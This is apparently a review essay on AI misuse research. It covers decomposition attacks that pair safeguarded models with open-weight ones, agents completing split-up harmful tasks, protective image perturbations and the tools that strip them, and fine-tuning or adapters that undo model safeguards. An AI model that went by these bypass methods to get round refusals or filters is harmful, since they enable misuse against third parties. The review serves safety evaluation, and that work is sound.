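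The test had only 50 questions, so another set built the same way could easily have produced results several points higher or lower. Completing a harmful task also requires much more than answering a multiple-choice question. Choosing the correct option may require only one missing fact, but acting on it would take equipment, practical skill and many further decisions.

### Results for newer models

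The closest replication on recent models is *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), in which a Microsoft team paired the strong models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four open-weight models whose refusals had been disabled. Their main tests were security exercises that a program can score, which avoids the problem of an unreliable AI judge.

A task counted toward uplift only if the strong model could solve it but refused to under a strict added policy, and the weak model failed it in three attempts with the same supporting software. In one set of 43 tasks, 14 met these conditions with GPT-5.5 as the strong model and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B as the weak one, and the pair solved 8. With the smaller Gemma 4 12B as the weak model, 21 tasks met the conditions, and the pair solved only 2.

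Success rates were lower on harder exercises involving flaws in real software projects. Gemma 4 31B with GPT-5.5 solved 3 of 9 eligible tasks, and another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer 30B, solved none of 22. On their own, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each solved 14 of 43 exercises, but Qwen gained nothing from GPT-5.5. As with Mistral and Mixtral two years earlier, two weak models with the same baseline differed in how well they could use help.

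These results probably overstate how much the pairing matters in practice for this kind of task. Without the added policy, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 exercises in the first set with its usual safeguards in place, so an attacker could have asked it for those solutions directly. The experiment shows that an attacker can benefit from a model's skill even when the model refuses the task, but Russinovich and colleagues had introduced that refusal for the experiment. Some of the successes may also be due to luck, since the weak model got three new attempts at tasks chosen because it had failed them.

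An AI judge also scored answers to harmful biology requests out of 100. Gemma 4 31B averaged 62 alone, 75 with the supporting software, and 83 with both the software and GPT-5.5. The software accounted for 13 of the 21 points gained, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate GPT-5.5's contribution. An evaluation therefore needs a baseline that includes everything the attacker has except the strong model.

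In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues kept the weak model fixed and changed only the model that answered the harmless-looking questions. Across 600 harmful goals, larger models from the same family tended to produce a more useful combined result. GPT-5.2 fully refused fewer than 2 percent of the questions and partly refused another 19 percent, but the partial refusals still contained relevant information. A test that counted them as successes for the safeguard would miss that information.

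Four AI models judged which results were more useful, and they often disagreed. In the comparison between GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3 32B, all four picked the same winner for only about a fifth of the goals. The study also compares strong models with one another and gives no success rate for the weak model alone, so it can't show how much uplift any strong model provides.

Liao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect better models to matter more. Let *R* be the probability that a model's answers to *k* harmless-looking questions combine into something forbidden. Let *R*\* be the same probability for an ideal model that has perfectly learned the patterns of answers in its training data. They prove that

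|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2),

where Δ now measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal model's. As a model improves, Δ shrinks and *R* must move closer to *R*\*. If the training data contain the pieces of something dangerous, *R*\* may be high, and a sufficiently good model will then be risky in combination. The bound is loose, however. With five questions, it tells us nothing once Δ reaches 0.4, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Small errors on each word add up over a long answer, so real models may well be past that point.

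*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful office and software tasks, such as tampering with financial records. Six of the agents completed at most 2.8 percent of the tasks when they received each one whole. When another model had divided the tasks into parts, and the agents had no memory of earlier parts, they completed between 42.7 and 68.3 percent. Most remaining failures were ordinary mistakes rather than refusals. About three quarters of the checks for success followed fixed rules, which makes these figures more dependable than those that rely entirely on an AI judge.

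A single agent carried out all the parts of a task, so this was not quite a pairing of strong and weak models. It shows that a compliant model may be unnecessary for the harmful steps if each step can be made to look harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues did test a compliant weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on the whole tasks, and it completed none of them. But that model is small and old by 2026 standards. One of the seven agents used GLM-5.3, a far more capable open-weight model. An attacker might be able to remove GLM-5.3's refusals and give it the whole task, so a baseline of zero probably understates what attackers can already do.

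### Whether uplift shrinks as open-weight models improve

Better open-weight models affect uplift in two opposite ways. They can do more without help, which leaves less for a strong model to add. They may also become better at using help. If help never turns a success into a failure, the uplift is

(1 − *w*) × *c*,

where *w* is the weak model's success rate alone and *c* is the share of its failures that the strong model's help turns into successes. Progress in open-weight models raises *w*, and it can raise *c* too. Uplift grows as long as the rise in *c* outweighs the loss from the smaller number of failures.

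Uplift was greater for the larger of the two Gemma models, which had fewer eligible tasks but solved a much higher share of them with GPT-5.5's help. Across all 43 exercises, that help added at least 8 successes (19 percentage points) for the larger model and 2 (5 points) for the smaller one.

On Brown and colleagues' biology questions, the uplift from GPT-5 fell when the much more capable Qwen2.5-72B replaced Qwen2.5-7B as the open-weight model. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68 percent alone and 78 percent with GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent both alone and with GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but partly because it refused some of the questions when asked directly. An attacker could remove those refusals, so GPT-5's real contribution was probably smaller.

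These results suggest that uplift on a given set of tasks rises and then falls as the weak model improves, because a very weak model can't use expert help and a very capable one doesn't need it. The results come from different tasks and models, so this remains a hypothesis until someone tests a long series of weak models on the same tasks.

An uplift of zero can mean that the attacker's model is already dangerous without help. Qwen3-235B alone answered more of the dangerous questions than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5's help. An attacker with Qwen3-235B could get the same answers without GPT-5, so GPT-5's safeguards no longer made a difference.

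How soon a task reaches that stage depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software vulnerabilities, reports a gap of about eight months on benchmarks and notes that other evaluators find shorter gaps. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in 2025, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The gap may be smaller on some dangerous subjects. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of practical biology knowledge in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model.

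If those estimates hold, a strong model's uplift on a particular task may often disappear within a year. The gap between release dates only roughly indicates how long the uplift lasts, because attackers may take longer to adopt a new model or lack the hardware to run it. They can also shorten that time by training an open-weight model on a strong model's harmless answers, a method that *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) examines.

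Meanwhile, new strong models make harder tasks possible, and uplift can reappear on those tasks. On a fixed set of questions, measured uplift would fall towards zero as open-weight models caught up, even if attackers were gaining just as much on tasks that the set didn't include. Evaluators would have to keep replacing the weak models and the questions that weak models had learned to answer.

Uplift could persist even if open-weight models caught up completely. Brown and colleagues point out that a company may run a model on much faster hardware than an attacker owns, or connect it to better tools and private data. An attacker with an exact copy of the model could still gain from using the company's version.

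## Protected images that pass through other image tools

The basic test of a protective perturbation is to run an AI editor directly on the protected photo and check whether the perturbation spoils the edit. In practice, other software often handles the photo first. A social network compresses it, an editing program shrinks it, or someone selects the part to change. Each of these steps can weaken the perturbation before the editor receives the photo, and the person editing it may not know it is protected.

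### How an owner computes a perturbation

Most AI image editors work in two stages. An encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller set of numbers, called a latent, and a generator then produces a new picture from the latent and the user's instruction. Protective perturbations work because changes too faint for people to notice can still alter the latent considerably.

*SPIN* (2026) sets out the calculation in a simple form. Let *x* be the photo, *δ* the perturbation and *G* the editor. The owner looks for the *δ* that makes

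*L*(*G*(*x* + *δ*), *G*(*x*))

as large as possible, where *L* measures the difference between the edit of the protected photo and the edit of the original. To keep *δ* faint, no colour value may change by more than a fixed limit, *ε*. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and common limits lie between 4 and 16.

The owner's program usually starts with a small random or blank pattern and works out how changing each colour value would affect *L*. It moves every value slightly in the direction that increases *L*, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats these steps hundreds of times. Because the editor stays the same throughout, the finished perturbation is tuned to that editor, including the picture size it expects.

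Schemes are designed to make the editor fail in different ways. PhotoGuard, an influential scheme from 2023, can push the latent towards that of a plain grey image. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, lead newer editors to copy the photo instead of changing it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, compute a single pattern for all photos, which can make an editor treat a picture of a dog as a picture of Ronaldo. The method in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) is meant to expose tampering rather than prevent it. It makes a protected photo look blank to a segmentation model, a program that outlines the objects in a picture, so that regions someone alters later stand out.

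A survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, puts the general requirement as

*F*(*g*(*x̃*)) ≠ *y*,

where *x̃* is the protected photo, *g* is whatever processing happens after release, *F* is the unwanted AI pipeline and *y* is the output that its user wants. A test on the unaltered file covers only the case in which *g* does nothing.

Ordinary image processing can weaken or remove a protective perturbation. Shrinking a photo averages neighbouring pixels, so small changes in opposite directions cancel. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and faint perturbations often consist of such detail. An upscaler enlarges a picture by filling in plausible new detail, which may replace the detail that carried the perturbation. A model that regenerates the whole picture redraws every pixel using what it has learned about ordinary images,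 and may leave the perturbation out. Cropping can discard the protected pixels altogether.

### Why shrinking a photo weakens its protection

The photos people share often have 10 to 30 megapixels, while current editors work on pictures of about 0.25 to 4 megapixels and shrink anything larger. The photo's owner doesn't know which editor someone will use or how much it will shrink the photo. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how this shrinking affects protections.

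They write *s* for the factor by which each side of the photo shrinks, so the number of pixels falls by a factor of *s*². For a 12-megapixel photo, *s* ranges from 1.7 to 7.1, depending on the editor. If *E*ₛ(*x*) is the latent that the editor computes after shrinking the photo by *s*, the effect of the perturbation is

*D*ₛ(*δ*) = ‖*E*ₛ(*x* + *δ*) − *E*ₛ(*x*)‖ ÷ ‖*E*ₛ(*x*)‖,

which is the change in the latent relative to its original size. A protection that works at most values of *s* still fails against an editor that uses one of the others. Guo and colleagues therefore look for the perturbation with the best worst case:

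max over *δ* of [min over *s* of *D*ₛ(*δ*)].

Standard methods applied to the full-size photo produce a perturbation close to random noise, in which the changes to neighboring pixels are mostly unrelated. Such a perturbation is "flat", meaning its energy (the average squared change) is spread evenly over coarse and fine patterns. A smaller picture has too few pixels to hold the finest patterns. Shrinking the photo by a factor of *s* keeps 1/*s* of the range of patterns in each dimension, so a flat perturbation keeps 1/*s*² of its energy.

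Reducing a 12-megapixel photo to 1 megapixel makes *s*² equal to 12, so about 8 percent of the energy remains. Because energy is a squared quantity, this doesn't mean that only 8 percent of the protection remains. The typical change to a colour value falls by a factor of the square root of 12, to about 29 percent of its original size, so a change of 4 levels out of 255 becomes about 1.2.

Guo and colleagues also measured the effect on finished edits of 2-megapixel photos. They used LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people, with 0 meaning identical. The edits of the protected and original photos differed by 0.157 when the editor used the photos at full size, 0.077 when *s* was 2 and 0.044 when *s* was 3. The last two figures are 49 and 28 percent of the first, close to the half and the third one would expect from how much the typical change shrinks. Even the full-size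 figure is low, because editors respond mainly to coarse patterns and a flat perturbation puts much of its energy into fine ones.

An owner could instead compute the perturbation on a 1-megapixel copy and enlarge it to fit the original. This preserves coarser patterns, but it suits only a limited range of sizes. In tests with one published protection on photos of about 11 megapixels, disruption fell from 0.189 to 0.077 as *s* rose from 2 to 8.

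When the size is uncertain, the usual approach is to try random sizes during the calculation and maximise the average effect. But the effect can still be weak at some sizes even when the average is good. When Guo and colleagues used this approach with their own measure of disruption, the score stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 for values of *s* up to 6, then dropped to 0.38 at 8.

### A remedy for unknown sizes

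Guo and colleagues propose a remedy, SRIM, that concentrates on the size at which the protection is currently weakest. For a 12-megapixel photo, SRIM uses six sizes to cover the likely range. At each step it picks one size, favouring those with the lowest recent scores, and adjusts the perturbation for it. Protecting a photo takes about three minutes on a powerful graphics card. Working at full size took 57 minutes for a 12.6-megapixel photo.

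The method can't protect every size as well as it could protect one, because the perturbation must divide its energy among patterns of different coarseness. Guo and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case protection declines only with the logarithm of the range of sizes, far more slowly than the 1/*s*² loss of a flat perturbation.

They tested 160 photos on four editors with two instructions, one asking for a watercolour and the other for a snowy scene. These are the lowest scores at any tested size:

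| Editor | Best published protection | New measure, averaged over sizes | SRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.192 | 0.382 | 0.463 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.184 | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.166 | 0.319 | 0.386 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.269 |

On the three FLUX.2 editors, SRIM's worst-case score is 2.3 to 2.4 times that of the best published protection. Only part of that gain comes from concentrating on the size where protection is weakest. On the first editor, the new measure of disruption alone raises the score from 0.192 to 0.382, about 70 percent of the total improvement. The gain is much smaller on InstructPix2Pix, an older editor.

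SRIM is subject to the same limit on each colour value as other methods, but its coarser patterns are more noticeable when someone views the photo at a reduced size. At equal visibility, its worst-case score was still slightly more than double that of the best published method (0.341 against 0.159).

SRIM's perturbation is designed to work at every image size, but compression and other processing still weaken it. In a test on 40 photos, compressing the reduced picture cut SRIM's worst-case score from 0.398 to 0.150, and the best published protection fell from 0.166 to 0.101. Under the harshest combination of processing steps, SRIM scored 0.077 and the other protection scored 0.070, so SRIM lost nearly all its advantage.

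The owner also needs a copy of the encoder. Guo and colleagues computed the protection against the public encoder that the three FLUX.2 editors share. Their results show that a protection can work on several editors that share an encoder, but not that it would work on a commercial editor whose encoder is secret.

### When the owner doesn't know which region will change

Many editing tools let the user mask a region of a photo and have an AI model redraw only that region, a technique called inpainting. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffusionGuard* that only the perturbation in the part the user keeps can affect the model, because the masked region is removed before the model processes the photo.

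The owner has to compute the perturbation without knowing which mask the user will choose. If the owner expects the user to keep a person's whole body and the user keeps only the face, much of the perturbation is lost. Masks around the same face can also differ, because a segmentation model traces a tight outline while a person with a brush draws a loose one. A protection that passes a test with the tight mask may fail with the loose one.

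*Markpainting* (2021) already addressed this problem by computing perturbations over many random rectangular masks, for cases where the owner can't predict which region someone will alter. Choi and colleagues start from an outline of the sensitive area, usually a face, and shift its edge inwards by random amounts as they compute the perturbation, so it has to work for a range of similar masks.

In the test, the researchers gave each of 42 images five masks, one from a segmentation model and four drawn by hand. They computed the protections with the first mask and tried ten editing instructions with every mask, for 2,100 edits in all. One score measured how well each edit followed the instruction, so a larger drop means better protection. With the first mask, PhotoGuard lowered the score by 3.23 points and DiffusionGuard by 5.45. With the other four, the drops were 0.99 and 2.45, so PhotoGuard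 kept 31 percent of its effect and DiffusionGuard kept 45 percent. Varying the mask during the calculation helped DiffusionGuard, but it still lost more than half of its effect on unfamiliar masks that marked the same sensitive area.

*Structure Disruption* (2025) likewise reports that its protection still disrupts edits made with unfamiliar masks, while a competing scheme works with the expected mask but fails completely with unfamiliar ones.

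These tests mostly used harmless instructions, such as moving a person to a hospital or a gym. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) instead examined a documented harm, AI edits that undress people without their consent. Such edits change the body and keep the face, whereas earlier tests typically kept the person and changed the background. To avoid involving real victims, Qiwei and colleagues applied four protections to pictures of 648 synthetic adults. Their defence score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that detection software found no nudity or exposed skin.

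Only one configuration of one protection did well. AdvPaint scored 0.951 when the edited region exactly matched the one used to calculate the protection. As the edited region grew, its score fell to 0.739, 0.457 and then 0.283. DiffusionGuard scored only 0.420 even with an exact match, despite its good results on other edits. When the owner and the attacker chose different kinds of region, every protection scored 0.40 or less, except some versions of DiffVax that left visible noise on the photo.

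AdvPaint still made a large difference after the first enlargement of the region. Its score fell from 0.951 to 0.739, but the score for unprotected pictures fell from 0.489 to 0.146, so AdvPaint added 0.59 after the enlargement, compared with 0.46 before it. Qiwei and colleagues describe the fall as a collapse. That word seems fair at larger sizes, where AdvPaint's scores moved towards those of unprotected pictures. An owner would still care about the absolute score, and 0.739 leaves many harmful edits at least partly successful.

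The study also casts doubt on how researchers usually measure protection. Two common scores, PSNR and SSIM, compare the edit of the protected photo with the edit of the unprotected one, pixel by pixel or patch by patch. Their correlations with the defence score were −0.16 and −0.18. An edit can differ greatly in colour or background and still show the person undressed. Qiwei and colleagues did not assess LPIPS, the score used in the resizing study, but it also measures how much the two edits differ, not whether the protection stopped the harmful edit. A high LPIPS score for a snowy landscape is therefore weak evidence that the protection would stop a different kind of misuse.

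All of these undressing tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that the earlier protections were designed for. That choice favours the protections, so an unfamiliar editing model can't explain their failures.

### Perturbations and watermarks after general image tools

Artists were among the first to rely on protective perturbations, hoping to stop others from training AI models to copy their style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that readily available tools, including upscalers, greatly weakened three popular protections. The makers of Glaze, one of the three, responded with a version designed to resist the study's attacks.

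In February 2026, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues reported in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that general-purpose image models removed protections in all eight of their case studies. The models needed no adaptation to the individual schemes, and in four studies they outperformed tools built specifically for removal.

Three of the case studies concerned watermarks, which have to remain detectable after processing. Zhang and colleagues write this requirement as

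*V*(*g*(*x̃*)) = 1,

where *V* is the detector and 1 means that it finds the mark. The unknown processing, *g*, is the same as in the requirement for perturbations.

A failed perturbation lets someone edit the photo, while a failed watermark leaves less evidence of where the picture came from. Because watermarks can fail, a missing one is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Finding one is more informative, provided nobody forged it.

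### Protections designed to survive processing

Designers of protections have responded by including likely processing steps in their calculations. *DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) does this for JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, more heavily at lower quality settings, and this rounding can erase an ordinary perturbation.

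DCT-Shield changes the rounded amounts directly, usually by up to one whole step. If the image is later compressed at a higher quality than the owner chose, the rounding is finer and the change largely survives. Heavier compression can still remove it. The owner can prepare for heavier compression, but this may make the change easier to see.

Bala and colleagues report better protection than earlier schemes after compression, cropping and a filter designed to remove perturbations. Their images were 512 by 512 pixels, so the results don't show what happens when an editor shrinks a 12-megapixel photo. The evidence for DCT-Shield is strongest on compression and the evidence for SRIM is strongest on resizing, but a shared photo can easily undergo both.

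Other schemes listed by Lee and colleagues include BlurGuard, which favours the coarse patterns that are more likely to survive filtering, and AntiPure, which is designed to resist removal by generative models. Choi and colleagues report that DiffusionGuard held up better than its rivals against three common removal methods, and that it still disrupted a newer version of the model they had computed it for.

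Pleimling and colleagues tested whether knowing about an attack is enough to stop it. They built their own removal tool into the calculations for two protections to look for perturbations that would survive it, but the tool still removed the perturbations. They regard coarse patterns as promising, but found that one watermark that used them had other serious weaknesses.

Commercial editors pose another problem, because outsiders can't inspect the models. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *MIRAGE* that earlier protections almost never worked on the editing services of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their method instead targets the filter that checks a photo before the service edits it. It perturbs a harmless photo to resemble prohibited content, so the service refuses to edit it whatever the instruction.

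Nasery and colleagues built the protective perturbation using public image-recognition and moderation models as stand-ins for the companies' secret filters. A perturbation that misleads several public models is more likely to mislead a hidden one too. The services refused to edit more than 88 percent of the protected photos. After ordinary processing such as compression, cropping or taking a screenshot, they still refused at least 72 percent in every test.

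The protection was much weaker against attackers who knew about it and had their own AI tools. In one test, refusals fell to 12.5 percent on two of the services, although the countermeasure also altered the appearance of the people in the images. An editor running on the attacker's own computer may have no such filter, and MIRAGE gave little protection against such editors. Nasery and colleagues suggest adding a second perturbation against known local editors, which showed some promise in early tests.

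MIRAGE also relies on companies tolerating filters that refuse harmless edits. Nasery and colleagues argue that they will, because producing a harmful image harms a company more than wrongly refusing an edit. But refusals also annoy paying customers, and a company might correct its filter once protected photos become common. The main tests allowed changes of up to 16 levels per colour value, four times the limit in most of the resizing experiments, and changes that large can leave visible marks. The refusals apply to everyone, so a friend who wanted to brighten the protected photo would need the original.

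### One chance to protect a published photo

The owner has to choose a perturbation before posting the photo. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the owner can't strengthen the perturbation in that copy, but that person can wait for better tools. Hönig and colleagues identified this as an inherent disadvantage for artists, even under their generous assumption that every picture an artist had put online was protected. In practice, older unprotected copies may still be available.

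The worst case over sizes extends naturally to tools. Suppose that *T* is the set of tools an attacker could use before editing, and *D*ₜ(*δ*) is the disruption that remains after tool *t*. An attacker who can try them all faces a protection of strength

min over *t* in *T* of *D*ₜ(*δ*).

With *δ* fixed, adding a tool to *T* can lower this minimum but never raise it. A new tool matters to a particular owner if it works better on that owner's photo than the existing ones, even if it doesn't defeat most protections. Pleimling and colleagues found that larger and more capable image models were better at removing protections, so general progress in image generation probably produces such tools even when nobody sets out to build them.

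Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about the approach overall. They note that AI models have remained sensitive to faint changes through a decade of new designs, so owners should be able to compute new perturbations for new models. That helps with photos people haven't posted yet, but an old perturbation may still stop working because a new model may be sensitive to different changes.

A protection that eventually fails can still be useful. It may stop someone who tries one convenient app and gives up, or delay an edit until it matters less. Nasery and colleagues say they aim to make misuse harder, which is a more realistic goal than permanent protection. How much harder it becomes depends on the tools people use, and most published tests provide little evidence about that.

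Zhang and colleagues' survey covers protections against face recognition, unauthorised training, harmful editing and automated access, as well as watermarks and other marks of origin. It separates tests on a fixed pipeline, tests with routine processing by people unaware of the protection, and tests against informed people who try to defeat it. The survey concludes that most protections have been tested mainly against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents. Good results against unaware users are weak evidence of protection against informed ones, and the survey identifies this gap as the place where claims of protection most often fail.

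Evidence from outside the laboratory is also scarce. Zhang and colleagues distinguish laboratory demonstrations from tests on external systems, such as commercial services, and from sustained everyday use. MIRAGE is unusual in having been tested on live services and against informed opponents, but live services change. Its success rate on xAI's Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June 2026, so Nasery and colleagues reran all their experiments on 10 June to get comparable figures. A photo protected at the start of the month could have had a different level of protection two weeks later, even if the file was unchanged.

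## Fine-tuned models and add-ons that undo a model's safeguards

A company that runs an image editor can quickly change the model behind it, but users of an open-weight model can make changes themselves. They fine-tune it to draw in a particular style, load adapters shared by strangers, or merge it with another model. Refusal training and unlearning work by adjusting a model's parameters, so later changes to those parameters can weaken these safeguards, even when the user doesn't intend to.

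A developer may adjust a model to make it safer and then test it. If a user later fine-tunes that model, the user is running a different model from the one the developer tested.

### Safety edits after ordinary fine-tuning

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an edit's effect survives fine-tuning in image models. They used model editing, which changes selected parameters directly instead of retraining, to stop models from producing violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures. They then fine-tuned the edited models for unrelated purposes, such as imitating the style of a cartoon series from 1,220 captioned images.

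The safety test used 50 prompts drawn at random from a benchmark of prompts associated with unsafe images. People rated each picture as safe, unsafe or undecidable, because automatic detectors often miss harmful content. The table shows how many of the 50 pictures were rated unsafe.

| Image model | Original | After the safety edit | After the edit and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10 | 2 | 5, 8 or 11, depending on the method |
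| FLUX.1-schnell | 11 | 3 | 7 |

With samples this small, the rise from 3 to 7 on FLUX could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 2 to 11 on Stable Diffusion is much harder to explain by chance. However, Stable Diffusion has a built-in filter that replaces suspect pictures with black squares. The filter blocked seven pictures from the edited model but none after two of the three kinds of fine-tuning, so it might previously have hidden some of the additional unsafe pictures.

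No FLUX pictures were blocked, which makes that comparison cleaner. He and colleagues also fine-tuned an unedited FLUX model, which produced 9 unsafe pictures. The edit therefore prevented 8 unsafe pictures before fine-tuning and only 2 afterwards.

The fine-tuning method that reversed edits most strongly across the study resulted in the fewest unsafe pictures in this test. A developer who checks durability with only one method may therefore learn little about how well edits withstand the others.

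*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same problem with concepts that developers have removed from image models. In one example, a model regained the ability to imitate Van Gogh after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The paper proposes a defence that, during fine-tuning, blocks the parameter changes most likely to restore the removed concept. This can help an honest user who wants to keep the safeguard, but an attacker could fine-tune the model without it.

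Researchers have also tried to make language models resist deliberate tampering. Their papers often report that a safeguard withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update of the parameters. According to *TamperBench* (2026), outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred steps. In the benchmark's own tests, current defences added after the main training largely failed.

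Adapters are also hard to test because people often load several at once. *LoRango* (2026) describes image adapters that each produced an unwanted result less than 5 percent of the time alone, but about 98 percent of the time when paired. Checking every pair in a collection of 1,000 adapters would take 499,500 tests, and some users load three or more.

### Harmless answers as training material

An attacker who splits tasks between two models needs the strong model each time, but fine-tuning can remove that need. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, published in January 2026, showed that an open-weight model got better at harmful tasks after being trained on a safeguarded model's harmless answers about a related subject.

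The study measured how much of the gap between the two models this training closed:

share of gap closed = (*F* − *W*) ÷ (*S* − *W*).

Here *W* is the open-weight model's score before the training, *F* is its score after, and *S* is the strong model's score without its safeguards. The top of the fraction is the misuse uplift, measured by answer quality instead of tasks completed. If the scores were 2 before training, 4 after and 7 for the strong model, the training would have closed 40 percent of the gap.

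Across eight harmful tasks, the open-weight model that gained most closed 39 percent of the gap. Two baselines, training an open-weight model on its own answers and training it on textbooks, produced little or no improvement, so neither the extra training alone nor the public information in those textbooks can explain the result.

An AI judge scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers. It agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 88 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an older method that counted technical keywords. But when the researchers planted serious errors in good answers, the judge lowered the score only about half the time. On tasks where one error can ruin the result, an attacker may therefore gain less than the score suggests.

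The strong model's safeguards still made some difference. In a separate comparison, training on openly harmful answers closed 51 percent of the gap and training on harmless ones closed 34 percent, so by this measure, restricting the attacker to harmless answers removed about a third of the gain.

The gain lasts because the training stores it in the open-weight model's parameters. Even if the company behind the strong model closes the attacker's account, improves its filters or withdraws the model, the attacker still has the improved copy. New strong models can also increase the gain. When the researchers trained the same open-weight model on answers from a later model, it closed 71 percent of the original gap. A risk assessment of an open-weight model can therefore go out of date when another company releases a better model.

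### The supply of altered image models

People who want an altered model often don't have to make one. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined eight websites where people share image models and found 23,947 models whose makers advertised them for uses that such websites prohibit or restrict.

Seven of the eight hubs publish policies, and Wang and colleagues sorted the uses that these policies prohibit or restrict into ten categories. They searched the hubs for 99 related keywords and found 42,906 candidates. They then used GPT-5 to examine the candidates' titles, tags, descriptions and sample pictures. It identified 28,948 as models that make images from text, and 23,947 of those as advertised for at least one prohibited or restricted use.

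Two experts checked 500 random examples at each of these two steps. GPT-5 was 92 percent accurate at the first and 90 percent at the second. Wang and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound because the search misses models whose makers hide their purpose. However, they count each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate model, so the number of distinct models among the 23,947 is smaller.

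The listed uses vary greatly in seriousness because a use is included if any one of the seven hubs restricts it. About 76 percent of the models were advertised for sexual content, some of which is legal in many countries, and 38 percent for material that infringes intellectual property, such as pictures of well-known characters. Around 1,100 were in the far more serious category of minors in sexual contexts.

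A model may not do what its maker advertises. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the advertised models, using an AI judge to rate how harmful their pictures were on a scale of 1 to 5. When used as advertised, the models averaged about 3.4 to 3.5, compared with 3.1 for the general-purpose models they were based on. The alterations made the pictures more harmful, but the original models already produced a good deal of harmful content.

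About 95 percent of the models were adapters. Hubs had mirrored about 41 percent of the models from other hubs. One archive listed 8,318 of them, and 997 of those (12 percent) were still available through it after their original hub had removed them. The day after a large hub tightened its rules in April 2025, many of its models appeared on the archive.

The models have also spread into other software. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 public software projects that used them, although the projects drew on only 216 of the models. The researchers identified just 15 as built for harmful services. Many of the others were general image tools, demonstrations or research, and 240 had too little documentation to classify. Two commercial services offered 3,930 of the models ready to run, so customers could use them without downloading anything or having a powerful computer.

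An evaluator who compares a new image model only with the original versions of older models would overstate its misuse uplift, because attackers already have versions altered to undo the safeguards.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge is harder to restore when a developer filters it out of the training data than when the model has only learned to suppress it. Fine-tuning has to teach the model any knowledge it never acquired, which takes longer and requires suitable data.

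O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, either on ordinary text or on text without documents related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

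The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Filtering therefore withstood the kind of unrelated fine-tuning that weakened the safety edits in image models.

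Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions with the help of an AI model, and the filtered models performed well when given a passage containing each answer. In a pipeline, a search tool could supply such passages and make up for what the filter had removed.

Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtered models that also had this safeguard often failed to answer even when given the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

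How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information could read it without the model. They also designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the passage. The test shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text, but it doesn't show whether the model can turn difficult research into practical help.

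Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of harm than for others. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that this sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

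### What it takes to undo the filtering

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what earlier safeguards withstood, but it isn't expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a language model.

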